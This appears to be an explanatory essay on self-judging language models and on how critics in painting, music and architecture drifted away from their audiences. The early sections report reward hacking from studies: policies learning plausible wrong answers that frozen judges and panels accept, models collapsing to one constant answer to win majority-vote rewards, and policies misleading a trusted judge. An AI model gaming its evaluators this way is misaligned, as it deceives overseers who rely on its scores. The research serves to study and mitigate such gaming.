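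After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on the test questions rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy grew from about 51 points to about 74, so more than two-thirds of the final gap existed before any training. When Zhou extended the loop to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still didn't move. Most of the gap's growth came early, and the high pass rate then left little room for more.

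A judge can accept more wrong answers after training even if the judge itself hasn't changed. Zhou froze the original judge and had it score answers to a smaller set of 128 questions, written before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. The wrong answers it accepted from after training were shorter on average than those from before, and were neatly laid out but contained an arithmetic mistake.

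A control run ruled out the training algorithm as the cause. Zhou repeated the procedure with the same data but rewarded exact matches with the reference answer instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap moved by less than one point. When the judge's approval was the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

Selection alone can produce the same effect. In another test, the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. The gap was 20 points when Zhou picked one program at random and 59 points when the model picked the one it judged best of the 16. The share of picked programs that passed their unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

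### How large the gap can get

The size of the gap depends on three quantities. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $c$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is

$$p = a\,c + (1-a)\,f,$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives the judge–truth gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-c).$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. Since $f$ is at most 1 and the second term is never negative, the gap is at most $1-a$.

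Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. If the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, it passes 190 + 720 = 910 answers. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy is 71 points, close to the 80 it would be if the judge accepted everything. If a second policy gets 840 right, the same judge passes 798 + 144 = 942 answers, and the gap is only 10 points. The judge has the same error rates in both cases, and its pass rate is nearly the same, but the gap is smaller because the second policy gives fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept.

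No judge can accept more than 100% of answers, so the acceptance rate has a ceiling. The experiments show how close training comes to it.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| 8B model, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
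| 4B model, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and requiring a brief structured reply. The 74-point gap therefore comes from a stress test and shouldn't be expected from a model working normally on grade-school mathematics. But a model training on problems at the edge of its ability also gets many of them wrong, so the gap could be large there even with reasoning on.

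The models are also small, at 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the effect doesn't always appear even when the conditions favour it. When Zhou repeated the loop with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the gap widened from 41 points to between 56 and 63 in three runs, but didn't widen in two others with the same settings.

### Errors that other judges also accept

An obvious defence against one judge's blind spot is to add another judge. Zhou gave the 4B model's wrong answers to four judges that had played no part in the training, and to a panel that accepted an answer only if all three members did.

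| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs, and the panel's average over all three was 65%. Every judge, including those from other companies, became more lenient towards the policy's mistakes, so the policy had learned more than the quirks of its own judge.

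Even if the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918), because each judge accepted so many. The remaining eight percentage points come from the judges making the same mistakes. Zhou's explanation is that they all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a wrong answer that looks plausible enough to all of them will pass any vote.

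Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three members accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share that a 14B judge outside the panel accepted from 56% to 85%.

### Answering before grading

The most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to count an acceptance only if the two matched. With this change, the judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. When Zhou had only told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9%. The test covered 128 questions with roughly 90 wrong answers, so the number accepted fell from more than 60 to about one.

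A judge that solves a problem independently will accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. The judge with the first prompt accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Whatever its instructions were, it can't have been solving the problems independently, and the answer it was shown must have influenced its own.

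Zhou also based the training reward on the judge's independent solution, this time hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished its own. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy stayed flat.

The method also depends on a judge that can solve the task. Qwen3-4B got 20% of the questions right as a policy but 93% as a judge, so it was marking work well within its ability. On the coding problems, committing to an answer first reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 38 points to 23, but raised it for the 1.7B judge from 59 to 64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers, so it can't be used for tasks like writing a short story, which have no single correct answer.

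### Rewarding the majority answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers that matched the most common of its 32 answers to each problem. This can work because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while right ones match. At its peak, the model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was about double its level before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers.

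The third set contained about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did when training used true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed just as the reward shot up. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward because the reward measures how well the model's answers match each other.

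Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a clearer example of this in Qwen2.5-3B, which they had trained on science questions for 846 steps. On a question about preparing a sucrose solution, the model's working reached the correct 68.4 grams. On another about the maximum speed of a wheel, it reached the correct formula. Both times the model then gave 0 as its final answer, and it received the full reward because all the other attempts at the same question had also ended in 0. The model could evidently still solve the problems, but its final answers no longer depended on the solutions.

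Further training doesn't move a model out of this state. Each update depends on how an answer's reward compares with the group's average, so when every answer earns the same reward, the updates are all zero. Someone monitoring only the reward would see a perfect score.

The results depend heavily on the starting model. In the majority-vote comparison by Rahman and colleagues, only a model specialised in mathematics improved, and rewards based on the model's own confidence led to collapse in every setting. A Llama model that had failed learned from majority votes after the researchers trained it on more mathematical text and on worked examples of reasoning.

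Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to check accuracy on the 1% of problems for which they had true answers, so they could stop training near the peak. The second was to keep only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. The third was to take the majority answers from the original model and never update them, which kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy. In this experiment, letting the judge change along with the policy brought little benefit and made training less stable.

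### The strength of the judge

Zhou's loop changed the judge and the policy together, which makes it hard to say how much the judge's ability matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, separated the two by training small policies against frozen judges on GSM8K. In judge hacking, the policy learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. For twelve combinations of policy and judge, Wang measured how much of the possible increase in false acceptances occurred. For example, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% later, a rise of 31 points out of a possible 84, or about 37%.

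The results for the smaller policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose accuracy was 33% at the start, show the pattern:

| Judge | Share of the possible increase in false acceptances | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 83% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 85% | 21% |

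Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training deteriorated less. Over the twelve combinations the correlation was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family the larger judge did better, but size isn't a reliable guide across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

Training on even the best judge's verdicts helped little. No combination raised accuracy on unseen problems by more than 4 points on average. The best judge accepted a solution to the problem about three children's pictures that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the larger policy gained 5.4 points but the smaller one made no detectable gain, so the judge may not be what limited the smaller policy.

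A self-judging model has no lead over its judge, so it matters whether a judge's absolute ability limits hacking or only its lead over the policy does. Wang found some evidence that absolute ability limits hacking. The 0.5B policy reached the halfway point against a 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy did against a 7B judge, even though the 3B judge had the larger lead. But twelve combinations of policy and judge are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

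The setup closest to self-judgment paired the 1.5B policy with a 1.5B judge from the same family. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99% while accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. Wang trained without the usual KL penalty, so the effect may be larger than in ordinary training.

### When good and bad answers become alike

A self-rewarding loop can also run out of useful comparisons. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed Llama-3.1-8B through four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini, an outside model, score both answers in each preference pair. The score gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. As the model improved, its worst answers improved too, and its answers grew more alike.

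DPO learns from exactly that difference. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the gradient of its loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the model already favours the chosen answer, relative to the reference model. The bracket contains the change that would make the chosen answer more likely, minus the change that would do the same for the rejected one. If the model represents the two answers almost identically, these nearly cancel and it learns almost nothing.

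The team kept the chosen and rejected answers different by using past and future versions of the model. A rejected answer could come from the original model, and a chosen answer from a temporary version trained further. Two such rounds took about as much computation as four ordinary ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, the ordinary loop's win rate rose from 11.0% after the first round to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. The modified loop reached 29.4%. Its answers were somewhat longer, but it still led by 27.9% to 19.9% after a correction for length.

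The ordinary loop therefore slowed down more than it failed, and slowing down isn't drift. A shrinking difference in quality between the compared answers might still contribute to drift, though the experiment did not test this. Suppose a judge's bias toward long answers adds 0.3 points to their scores. If the better answer leads by 0.9 points on quality, the bias rarely changes the outcome, but if it leads by only 0.1, a longer, worse answer will often win. As the difference shrank, a constant bias would determine more of the training labels in each round.

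### A judge that improved

The best evidence that a judge can change during training without getting worse comes from Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*. Their system has three parts. A Challenger writes tasks that the Solver will find difficult, the Solver learns to answer them, and a Judge, which is a reward model, scores the answers. The Judge then trains too, but it never learns from its own scores. Its preference pairs take their labels from the way the system produced the answers:

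- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer that the system builds by splitting the task into parts, solving each and combining the results counts as better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt.

Over ten rounds, the Judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an outside test of reward models, rose slightly, from 92.61% to 93.95%. Accuracy on hard pairs, in which the better answer is plain and the worse one has the more elaborate style, rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. Accuracy on easy pairs, in which the better answer also has the more elaborate style, slipped from 97.40% to 96.66%. The Judge had come to rely less on style, which is encouraging because one might fear that a system trained on its own output would rely on it more.

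With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, the Solver's average score also rose, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. Two earlier methods without a trainable judge peaked after two rounds. A version of J-Zero with a frozen Judge did about as well as the full version for three rounds, then levelled off, finishing at 52.7 on checkable tasks and 16.4 on open-ended ones. Most of the gain therefore didn't require training the Judge, but the later gains did.

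This seems to contradict the majority-vote experiments, in which freezing the source of the labels helped. The most likely reason is that the labels come from different sources. A majority vote rewards whatever the model already says most often, so labels that are updated during training change with the policy, whether or not it is improving. J-Zero's labels instead depend on an assumption about which procedure gives better answers, which can hold even when the Judge is wrong.

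The training labels can also be wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in the training pairs. In the first round, it preferred the answer built from parts only 21% of the time, so most of the labels favoring that answer were wrong. By the fourth round it preferred that answer more than half the time, and later 70–80% of the time. For the other kind of pair, its agreement with the labels fell from 88% to about 66%, so at least one kind was mostly reliable throughout.

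"Zero data" in the paper's title describes only the loop. The Judge began as a strong reward model that another team had already trained. RM-Bench is a fixed set of answers, so a good result there doesn't rule out blind spots in how the Judge scores the Solver's latest work. The rise in accuracy on checkable tasks is better evidence against such blind spots, but the open-ended scores are not, because other AI judges gave them.

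### Tasks without a right answer

Researchers need human ratings to tell whether a model judging stories, advice or jokes is drifting from its audience's preferences, but they have little such data from long training runs. In the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding experiments of 2024, they checked the judges against human rankings for only two and four rounds, respectively. Longer runs on mathematics measured correctness rather than human preference. They show that a policy can learn to exploit a judge's errors, but not how quickly a judge's taste would diverge from its readers'.

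Some exploits are obvious without a panel. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to continue conversations as a person would, with the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge. The models learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word, ask needless questions and put several possible replies in brackets. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks, but others appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. This fits the mathematics results, where stronger judges were harder to exploit.

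A stronger judge may only make the exploits less obvious. Wang describes a 2026 study in which Liu and colleagues trained policies on tasks without checkable answers. The policies easily exploited judges that didn't reason before scoring. Policies trained with judges that did reason scored well with a separate, trusted judge, but partly because they had learned to write answers that misled that judge too.

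Humour is a harder test because judging it is almost entirely a matter of taste. In an informal 2025 experiment, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and repeated rounds of reinforcement learning trained Qwen to score higher. One commenter replied "Goodhart's law!", the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. No humans scored the jokes in the training loop, so we can't tell from a higher score alone whether a joke was funnier or better suited to GPT-4.1's sense of humour.

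*Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) used more safeguards. Two models talked in everyday situations, such as sorting a supply closet, and the policy was not told to be funny. Its reward came partly from an audience model, which estimated the probability that a remark would draw laughter. Other parts of the reward kept replies on topic and penalised repetition, so that the policy would not be rewarded for nonsense or for cues planted for the judge. The humour score improved by 0.0092, short of the registered target of 0.015. The safeguards may have left the policy with little it could learn, or the audience model may have been too weak a guide. Researchers would need human listeners to separate those explanations and to find out whether the small improvement made anyone laugh.

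## How did art and architecture come to be judged by standards their audiences did not share?

The experiments on self-judging models lasted a few rounds or a few hundred training steps, whereas painters, composers and architects have judged one another's work for generations. Critics have accused all three professions of losing touch with their audiences. In *The Market of Symbolic Goods* (1971), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a well-known explanation of how that could happen. French painting, American concert music and modern architecture fit his explanation to very different degrees.

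### Producers who work for other producers

Bourdieu distinguished two kinds of cultural market. In large-scale production, companies compete for the biggest possible public, as with hit songs, which are made for people who don't write songs. In what he called the field of restricted production, artists work mainly for other artists, who are both their most valued customers and their competitors. Most readers of experimental poetry, for example, write or teach poetry.

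He thought this kind of separation reinforces itself. Once artists stop depending on ordinary buyers, they earn esteem by departing from recent work in ways their peers can recognise. People who haven't followed those departures find the new work harder to understand and lose interest, so peers make up a growing share of the remaining audience.

Critics change too, and begin to interpret the artist's intentions instead of giving the public a verdict. Bourdieu quotes a historian's explanation that French critics remembered how their predecessors had failed to recognise great painters, and were so afraid of doing the same that they stopped judging at all.

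Bourdieu also suggested measuring how closed a field is by ranking its members twice, once by sales or public fame and once by their standing among their peers, and seeing how much the two lists differ. This is close to measuring the disagreement between judge and audience, with sales used instead of a panel to gauge what the audience prefers. If he is right, the disagreement should be widest where outsiders neither pay for the work nor judge it, and narrow where artists need outside buyers.

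### The Academy, the Salon and the dealers

The French Royal Academy of Painting and Sculpture, founded in 1648, had more control over its art than any developer has over an AI judge. According to a nineteenth-century history that Bourdieu quotes, only members could practise under Charles Le Brun, the painter who dominated the Academy, and nobody could teach anywhere else. For a quarter of a century, the Academy also had the exclusive right to carry out the state's commissions. It therefore trained the painters, judged their work and received the money from state commissions.

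The Revolution abolished the Academy, but its successor, the Académie des Beaux-Arts, kept much of its influence over training. Students copied engravings, then drew plaster casts, then drew from life. The best competed for the Prix de Rome, which paid for several years of study in Italy. After that, a painter's career depended on the jury that chose what to hang at the Salon, the state's major public exhibition. *Paris Salon* (Escoto, 2025) describes it as the only jury that mattered for a long time.

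In 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon rejected well over half of the works submitted. The artists protested, and Napoleon III had the rejected works hung in another part of the same building so that the public could judge for itself. This exhibition, the Salon des Refusés, included paintings by Édouard Manet, Camille Pissarro and James Whistler.

The emperor had in effect arranged an outside check on the jury, and much of the public took the jury's side. Crowds came to laugh, especially at Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, which is now among the most admired paintings of its century. The test wasn't fair, because visitors knew that the jury had rejected everything on the walls, and labels can sway judgments, as they did in Haverals and Martin's experiment. But jury and public largely agreed, so there is little sign here that the jury had drifted away from a discerning public. Those who disagreed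 were mostly other painters, along with a few critics and collectors.

In *Canvases and Careers*, Harrison and Cynthia White (1965) attributed the jury's later decline more to the number of painters than to taste. The official system trained far more painters than the state and the Salon could support. The Salon also judged one canvas at a time, while painters needed an income for life. Dealers could provide that income by buying an artist's work year after year, and critics could explain the work to buyers. In the Whites' account, dealers and critics were marginal under the Academy but became the core of a new system with the Impressionists.

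Saint-Raymond (2019), in *Revisiting Harrison and Cynthia White's Academic vs. Dealer-Critic System*, tested this account on Paris auction records. She estimated separately how much more a work sold for when the catalogue mentioned that it had been shown at the Salon and when it mentioned an exhibition elsewhere, such as at a dealer's gallery. She controlled for size, medium and other features.

| Year of sale | Works in the analysis | Difference with a Salon mention (francs) | Difference with another exhibition (francs) |
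|---|---|---|---|
| 1875 | 2,102 | +2,528 | +5,791 |
| 1900 | 2,645 | +16,210 | +3,069 |
| 1925 | 4,853 | −4,689 (indistinguishable from zero) | +45,418 |

The franc lost much of its value during and after the First World War, so the figures are best compared across a row. In 1875, a year after the first Impressionist exhibition, shows outside the Salon were already associated with higher prices. In 1900, when the dealers should have been in charge, a Salon mention was associated with a much larger price difference than a mention of any other exhibition. The Salon's advantage was gone only in the 1925 sales. These are associations, and good paintings were presumably more likely to be exhibited anywhere, but the figures suggest that buyers relied on both kinds of judge for decades. Saint-Raymond describes the Salon and the market before 1880 as complementary rather than rival.

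Bourdieu thought painting was the most complete example of a field closing in on itself, because painters gave up storytelling and then realism to work on problems specific to painting. Nineteenth-century painting only partly fits his account. The Impressionists' early admirers included many fellow artists, as he would expect, but dealers had to sell the pictures to people who didn't paint. He allows for this, saying that difficult work tends either to appear before it has a market or to have no customers except other producers. Impressionism found its market, so the gap between its supporters and the wider public narrowed after 1863.

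### Composers and the university

In 1913, listeners in Vienna disrupted a concert of music by Arnold Schoenberg and his circle. Schoenberg then said he would take part in such events only if the tickets prohibited disturbances. According to the Arnold Schönberg Center, he reasoned that an unhappy concertgoer has no more right to spoil a performance than an unhappy tenant has to wreck the landlord's property.

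In November 1918 Arnold Schoenberg founded a society in Vienna to perform new music in private. Only subscribers could attend, and critics were barred, according to the encyclopedia entry *Society for the Private Performance of Music*. Members paid what they could afford and didn't learn the programme in advance, according to WPR's *The Society for Private Musical Performance*. They therefore could not stay away from a piece they expected to dislike. The society gave 353 performances of 154 works in 117 concerts before hyperinflation ended its activities in December 1921, according to Mahlerfest's *Strauss's Emperor Waltz, Arnold Schoenberg and the Verein für musikalische Privataufführungen*.

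The society shut out reviewers and hecklers but admitted paying lay listeners, and its stated aim was to serve them. The composer Alban Berg wrote in the prospectus for the 1919–20 season that the society was "not for the composers, but for the audience" (quoted in Guittart, 2023, *Clarity and Precision*). It had about 300 members, and Schoenberg's own music didn't dominate the programmes. Ravel's *Gaspard de la nuit* had seven performances, and two of Schoenberg's recent piano pieces had six. The repetition gave listeners a chance to form a second opinion, which they seldom got with new music.

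Forty years later, the American composer Milton Babbitt proposed doing without those listeners. He taught at Princeton and was a leading figure in serialism, which grew out of Schoenberg's twelve-tone method, where a composer puts the twelve notes of the chromatic scale in a fixed order and derives a piece's melodies and chords from it. Some later composers ordered durations and loudness similarly. In *Who Cares if You Listen?*, Babbitt (1958) argued that the public's indifference to advanced music was inevitable and might even be useful. The magazine *High Fidelity* chose that title in place of his own, "The Composer as Specialist", and the change appalled him (Cullingford, 2011, *Obituary*).

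Babbitt gave four reasons why the new music was hard to follow:

- It used notes more "efficiently", with less redundancy. Someone reading English can fill in a missing letter, and someone hearing a familiar kind of tune can often guess its ending. Advanced music offers less help of this kind, so a listener who misses something can't easily recover it.
- Each sound mattered in five ways at once: its pitch class (its note name, regardless of octave), register, loudness, duration and tone colour. Mishearing one of them could distort the listener's sense of how the sound related to the rest.
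- Each piece established many of its own principles, so knowing other pieces helped less.
- Its composers built on a detailed theory of earlier music, and listeners needed comparable knowledge.

Babbitt compared the dissatisfied concertgoer to a layman who wanders into a lecture on "Pointwise Periodic Homeomorphisms" and announces that he didn't like it. When someone asks why, he says that the hall was chilly, the lecturer's voice was unpleasant and his dinner had upset his stomach. Nobody thinks mathematics should change as a result. Babbitt therefore urged composers to withdraw completely from public concerts into private performance and electronic music. Under his proposal, universities, which had already trained many of the composers, would support them as they supported scientists.

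The comparison is weakest on the point most relevant to drift, which is how experts can discover that they are wrong. Mathematicians at the lecture can check the proof whether or not they enjoyed it, but Babbitt doesn't identify any way for a composer's colleagues to check their judgment. His example of delayed success is Anton Webern, whose music had a tiny following when he died in 1945. By 1958 a major company had recorded all of it. Yet Babbitt suspected that this was mainly because Webern had influenced other composers, so the evidence of his success still comes largely from inside the profession.

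Babbitt's description otherwise matches Bourdieu's restricted field almost exactly. The audience consisted mainly of fellow professionals, most performers avoided the music, and a university salary would replace ticket sales. Universities also trained the next generation. Bourdieu thought a much larger share of musicians than of painters had an academic education, which would make music more self-contained than painting. But Babbitt was describing his own experience to make a case, and he gave no attendance figures or surveys of listeners.

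In a 1999 article, the music theorist Joseph Straus disputed what he called the myth of serial "tyranny", the popular claim that serialists took over American music and forced young composers to write as they did. He counted how often serial composers appeared in academic posts, performances, publications, recordings, prizes and press coverage in the 1950s and 1960s. According to New Music USA's *No Common Practice*, they appeared "roughly 15 percent of the time". Babbitt's essay supports Straus on one point. Babbitt complained that those who awarded prizes and commissions condemned music without letting its composers face their accusers, which suggests that serialists did not control those awards.

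Others were not persuaded. In *From One of the Horses' Mouths*, the composer and critic Kyle Gann (2005) rejected the claim that young composers had felt no pressure to use twelve-tone technique, and endorsed Anthony Tommasini's charge in the *New York Times* that Straus had skewed the count. Schmelz (2010), reviewing Straus's later book *Twelve-Tone Music in America*, thought the section on serial tyranny showed the limits of Straus's methods, and wanted a history that also covered listeners, patrons and institutions.

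Serialists could hold only 15% of posts nationally and still have a lot of power in some departments. Suppose a country has 200 posts for composers and serialists hold 30 of them. If 20 of those 30 are among the 40 posts at the most prestigious departments, serialists hold half the posts there and only about 6% elsewhere. A student at one of those departments could honestly remember a tyranny, even though serialists held a small share of posts nationally. Straus has acknowledged a deep debt to Babbitt, but counts of posts and prizes are still better evidence about the whole country than memories of graduate school.

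The figure rules out that American composers as a whole became one closed community with serialist standards. It is much weaker evidence on whether serialists' standards differed from their listeners', because a small group can also be isolated. Serialists' influence in universities didn't last. New Music USA's *Dirty Dozens* observes that serialism especially appealed to university-based composers in those decades, but that concerts featuring a new, strictly serial work later became rare.

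### Architects and lay people

In architecture, researchers have shown the same buildings to professionals and the public and compared their ratings. Robert Hershberger did this in 1969 and found significant differences between architects and non-architects on 53 of 125 comparisons, where chance would produce about six.

Brown and Gifford (2001), in *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings*, also asked whether architects know what the public likes. Eight architects and 27 lay people rated photographs of 42 large buildings from the 1980s and 1990s on a scale from 1 ("terrible architecture") to 10 ("excellent architecture"). Another 25 architects, with an average of 22 years in practice, predicted how a typical lay person would rate each building.

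The architects' average rating was 4.11 and the lay people's was 5.55. Across the 42 buildings, the correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.14. If ratings follow a roughly normal distribution, a correlation of $r$ means that two groups put a random pair of buildings in the same order with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

For $r = 0.14$ this is 54%, barely better than chance. Disagreement within the groups doesn't explain the low correlation, because each group's average ratings were highly reliable (0.83 for architects and 0.85 for lay people). With only 42 buildings, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.43.

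When Brown and Gifford asked these architects to predict the lay ratings, most of them gave answers that reflected their own profession's taste. They correctly expected the public to be more generous overall, with an average prediction of 5.37, but they couldn't tell which buildings it would like. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the lay ratings and 0.74 with the other architects' own opinions. They expected lay people to give Michael Graves's Disney headquarters in California 2.44, and it got 7.26. Individual architects' correlations with the lay ratings ranged from −0.31 to 0.47, and experience made no detectable difference.

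A Czech team got a very different result from younger people. In *Differences between young architects' and non-architects' aesthetic evaluation of buildings*, Šafárová, Pírko and colleagues (2019) showed 40 family houses to 54 architecture students and recent graduates and 55 of their peers, all aged 20 to 28. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.78, which means they would put about 78% of pairs of houses in the same order. Their average ratings were almost identical (5.08 and 5.09), but these averages mask large differences between types of house.

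| Type of house | Young architects | Peers | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 7.56 | 6.16 | +1.0 |
| Modern, with a flat roof | 7.51 | 5.77 | +1.2 |
| Prefabricated, from a catalogue | 3.66 | 5.33 | −1.3 |
| "McMansion", oversized with mixed styles | 1.59 | 3.11 | −1.2 |

The young architects and their peers ranked the four types in the same order, but the architects' average ratings ranged over six points and their peers' over three. The architects held the same preferences more strongly. They also overestimated how much they differed from their peers. Their predictions of lay ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual ratings, which was lower than the correlation for their own ratings.

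Šafárová and colleagues suggest that architects' taste shifts later, well into their careers. The choice of buildings may matter as much. Brown and Gifford took their photographs from architectural journals and books, so architects had in a sense already approved every building. That selection leaves out buildings that both architects and the public would dislike, which lowers the correlation between their ratings. The Czech set included ten McMansions, which nearly everyone rated poorly, and this raises the correlation. Neither figure is a general measure of how much architects' taste differs from the public's.

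Kinnunen (2022) reviewed 35 studies published between 1969 and 2021 for a Finnish master's thesis on the visual preferences of architects and lay people, *Arkkitehtien ja ei-arkkitehtien visuaalisten preferenssien eroista*. Architects usually agreed with one another more than lay people did, were more critical and preferred different styles. The two groups agreed more about the worst buildings, and both liked some of the same buildings. Kinnunen also found that the studies varied widely in quality, especially in how researchers chose photographs and accounted for participants' backgrounds.

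The public's taste is often summed up as a preference for tradition. Stamps and Nasar (1997), in *Design review and public preferences*, confirmed earlier findings that people tend to dislike modern or atypical styles and prefer popular or traditional ones. Polls by advocates have produced more dramatic numbers but deserve less weight. In *Building Design*, an advocate of traditional architecture cites a poll by his own side in which 79% of people chose a classical facade and 17% a modernist one. He describes the modernist facade as "bland and repetitive", so the poll may have measured a dislike of dull buildings. He also cites an American poll, commissioned by the National Civic Art Society, in which 72% preferred classical federal buildings. The society campaigns for classical design.

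A simple preference for tradition does not easily explain some of the academic results. The Czech lay group rated flat-roofed modern houses at least as highly as conventional ones from a catalogue. Brown and Gifford's lay participants rated I. M. Pei's Bank of China Tower, a glass skyscraper in Hong Kong, at 7.67, slightly higher than the architects did.

### Learning an architect's taste

All of these comparisons measure a gap at a single point in time. The main evidence that architects' taste changes comes from architecture schools. In research reported in 1996, Margaret Wilson interviewed fifteen students from each year of training at two British schools, one at a northern university and one at a southern polytechnic. The students sorted pictures of buildings into groups by criteria they chose themselves, and Wilson compared the results between year groups.

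Students in later years used more abstract ideas and judged the buildings differently, relying heavily on architectural style. Those at the same school tended to like the same buildings, but the two schools favoured different styles. This difference suggests that students were learning their school's taste as well as general skills, since getting better at judging quality would presumably have moved preferences at both schools in a similar direction. Applicants may also have chosen a school whose style they already liked.

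Later work also found that students' thinking changes. In *Aesthetic Differences between Freshmen and Pre-architects*, Erdogan, Akalin and colleagues (2010) asked 43 first-year and 40 final-year students at a Turkish university to group 21 contemporary buildings. About three-quarters of the first-years' groupings relied on concrete features such as materials or an unusual appearance, while about two-thirds of the final-years' relied on impressions, meaning or style. Style accounted for 1.5% of the first-years' groupings and 20.8% of the final-years'. But the study measured how students describe buildings, and people can learn a new vocabulary without changing what they like. Šafárová and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Purcell and Nasar in which first-year students' preferences were closer to those of non-architects than third-years' were.

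Students learn much of this in the design studio, where they present projects to tutors and visiting reviewers, nearly all of whom are architects. That part of the profession resembles Bourdieu's field, because people who produce buildings judge others who hope to. But architecture is funded differently. Architects can't withdraw from the public as Babbitt recommended, because a building needs a client, and most clients are developers, companies or public bodies. On Bourdieu's account, this dependence on outside money should keep the gap between architects and the public small, yet Brown and Gifford found that experienced architects' ratings had almost nothing in common with lay people's. This may be partly because the client who pays for an office block seldom works in it or walks past it every day. Outside money can bring judges closer to their audience only if it comes from that audience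 or from someone who has to please it.

Architecture schools may select students for their taste as well as teach it. The website Architectural Blatherations argues that architectural education favours students who arrive with cultural capital, Bourdieu's term for advantages such as a cultivated manner and taste. The Turkish results are consistent with this, because 19 of the 43 first-year students already sorted buildings much as the final-year students did.

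Researchers can separate selection from training by following the same students over time, but not by comparing different students in different years. In one study that followed the same students, 37 architecture students and 25 design students rated buildings, paintings and posters at the start of their first semester and again at the start of their second. Agreement among the students rose in general, but the architecture students did not converge in their ratings of buildings. A single semester may be too short to show the change that Wilson saw across a whole course.

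## How did scientific fields come to reward work that outsiders had less use for?

Babbitt wanted composers to have the independence from the public that mathematicians already had. Four years later, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that this independence helps explain why science progresses. He observed that scientists address their work almost exclusively to other scientists, who also judge it, and he thought even the most obscure poet cared more about lay opinion than scientists did.

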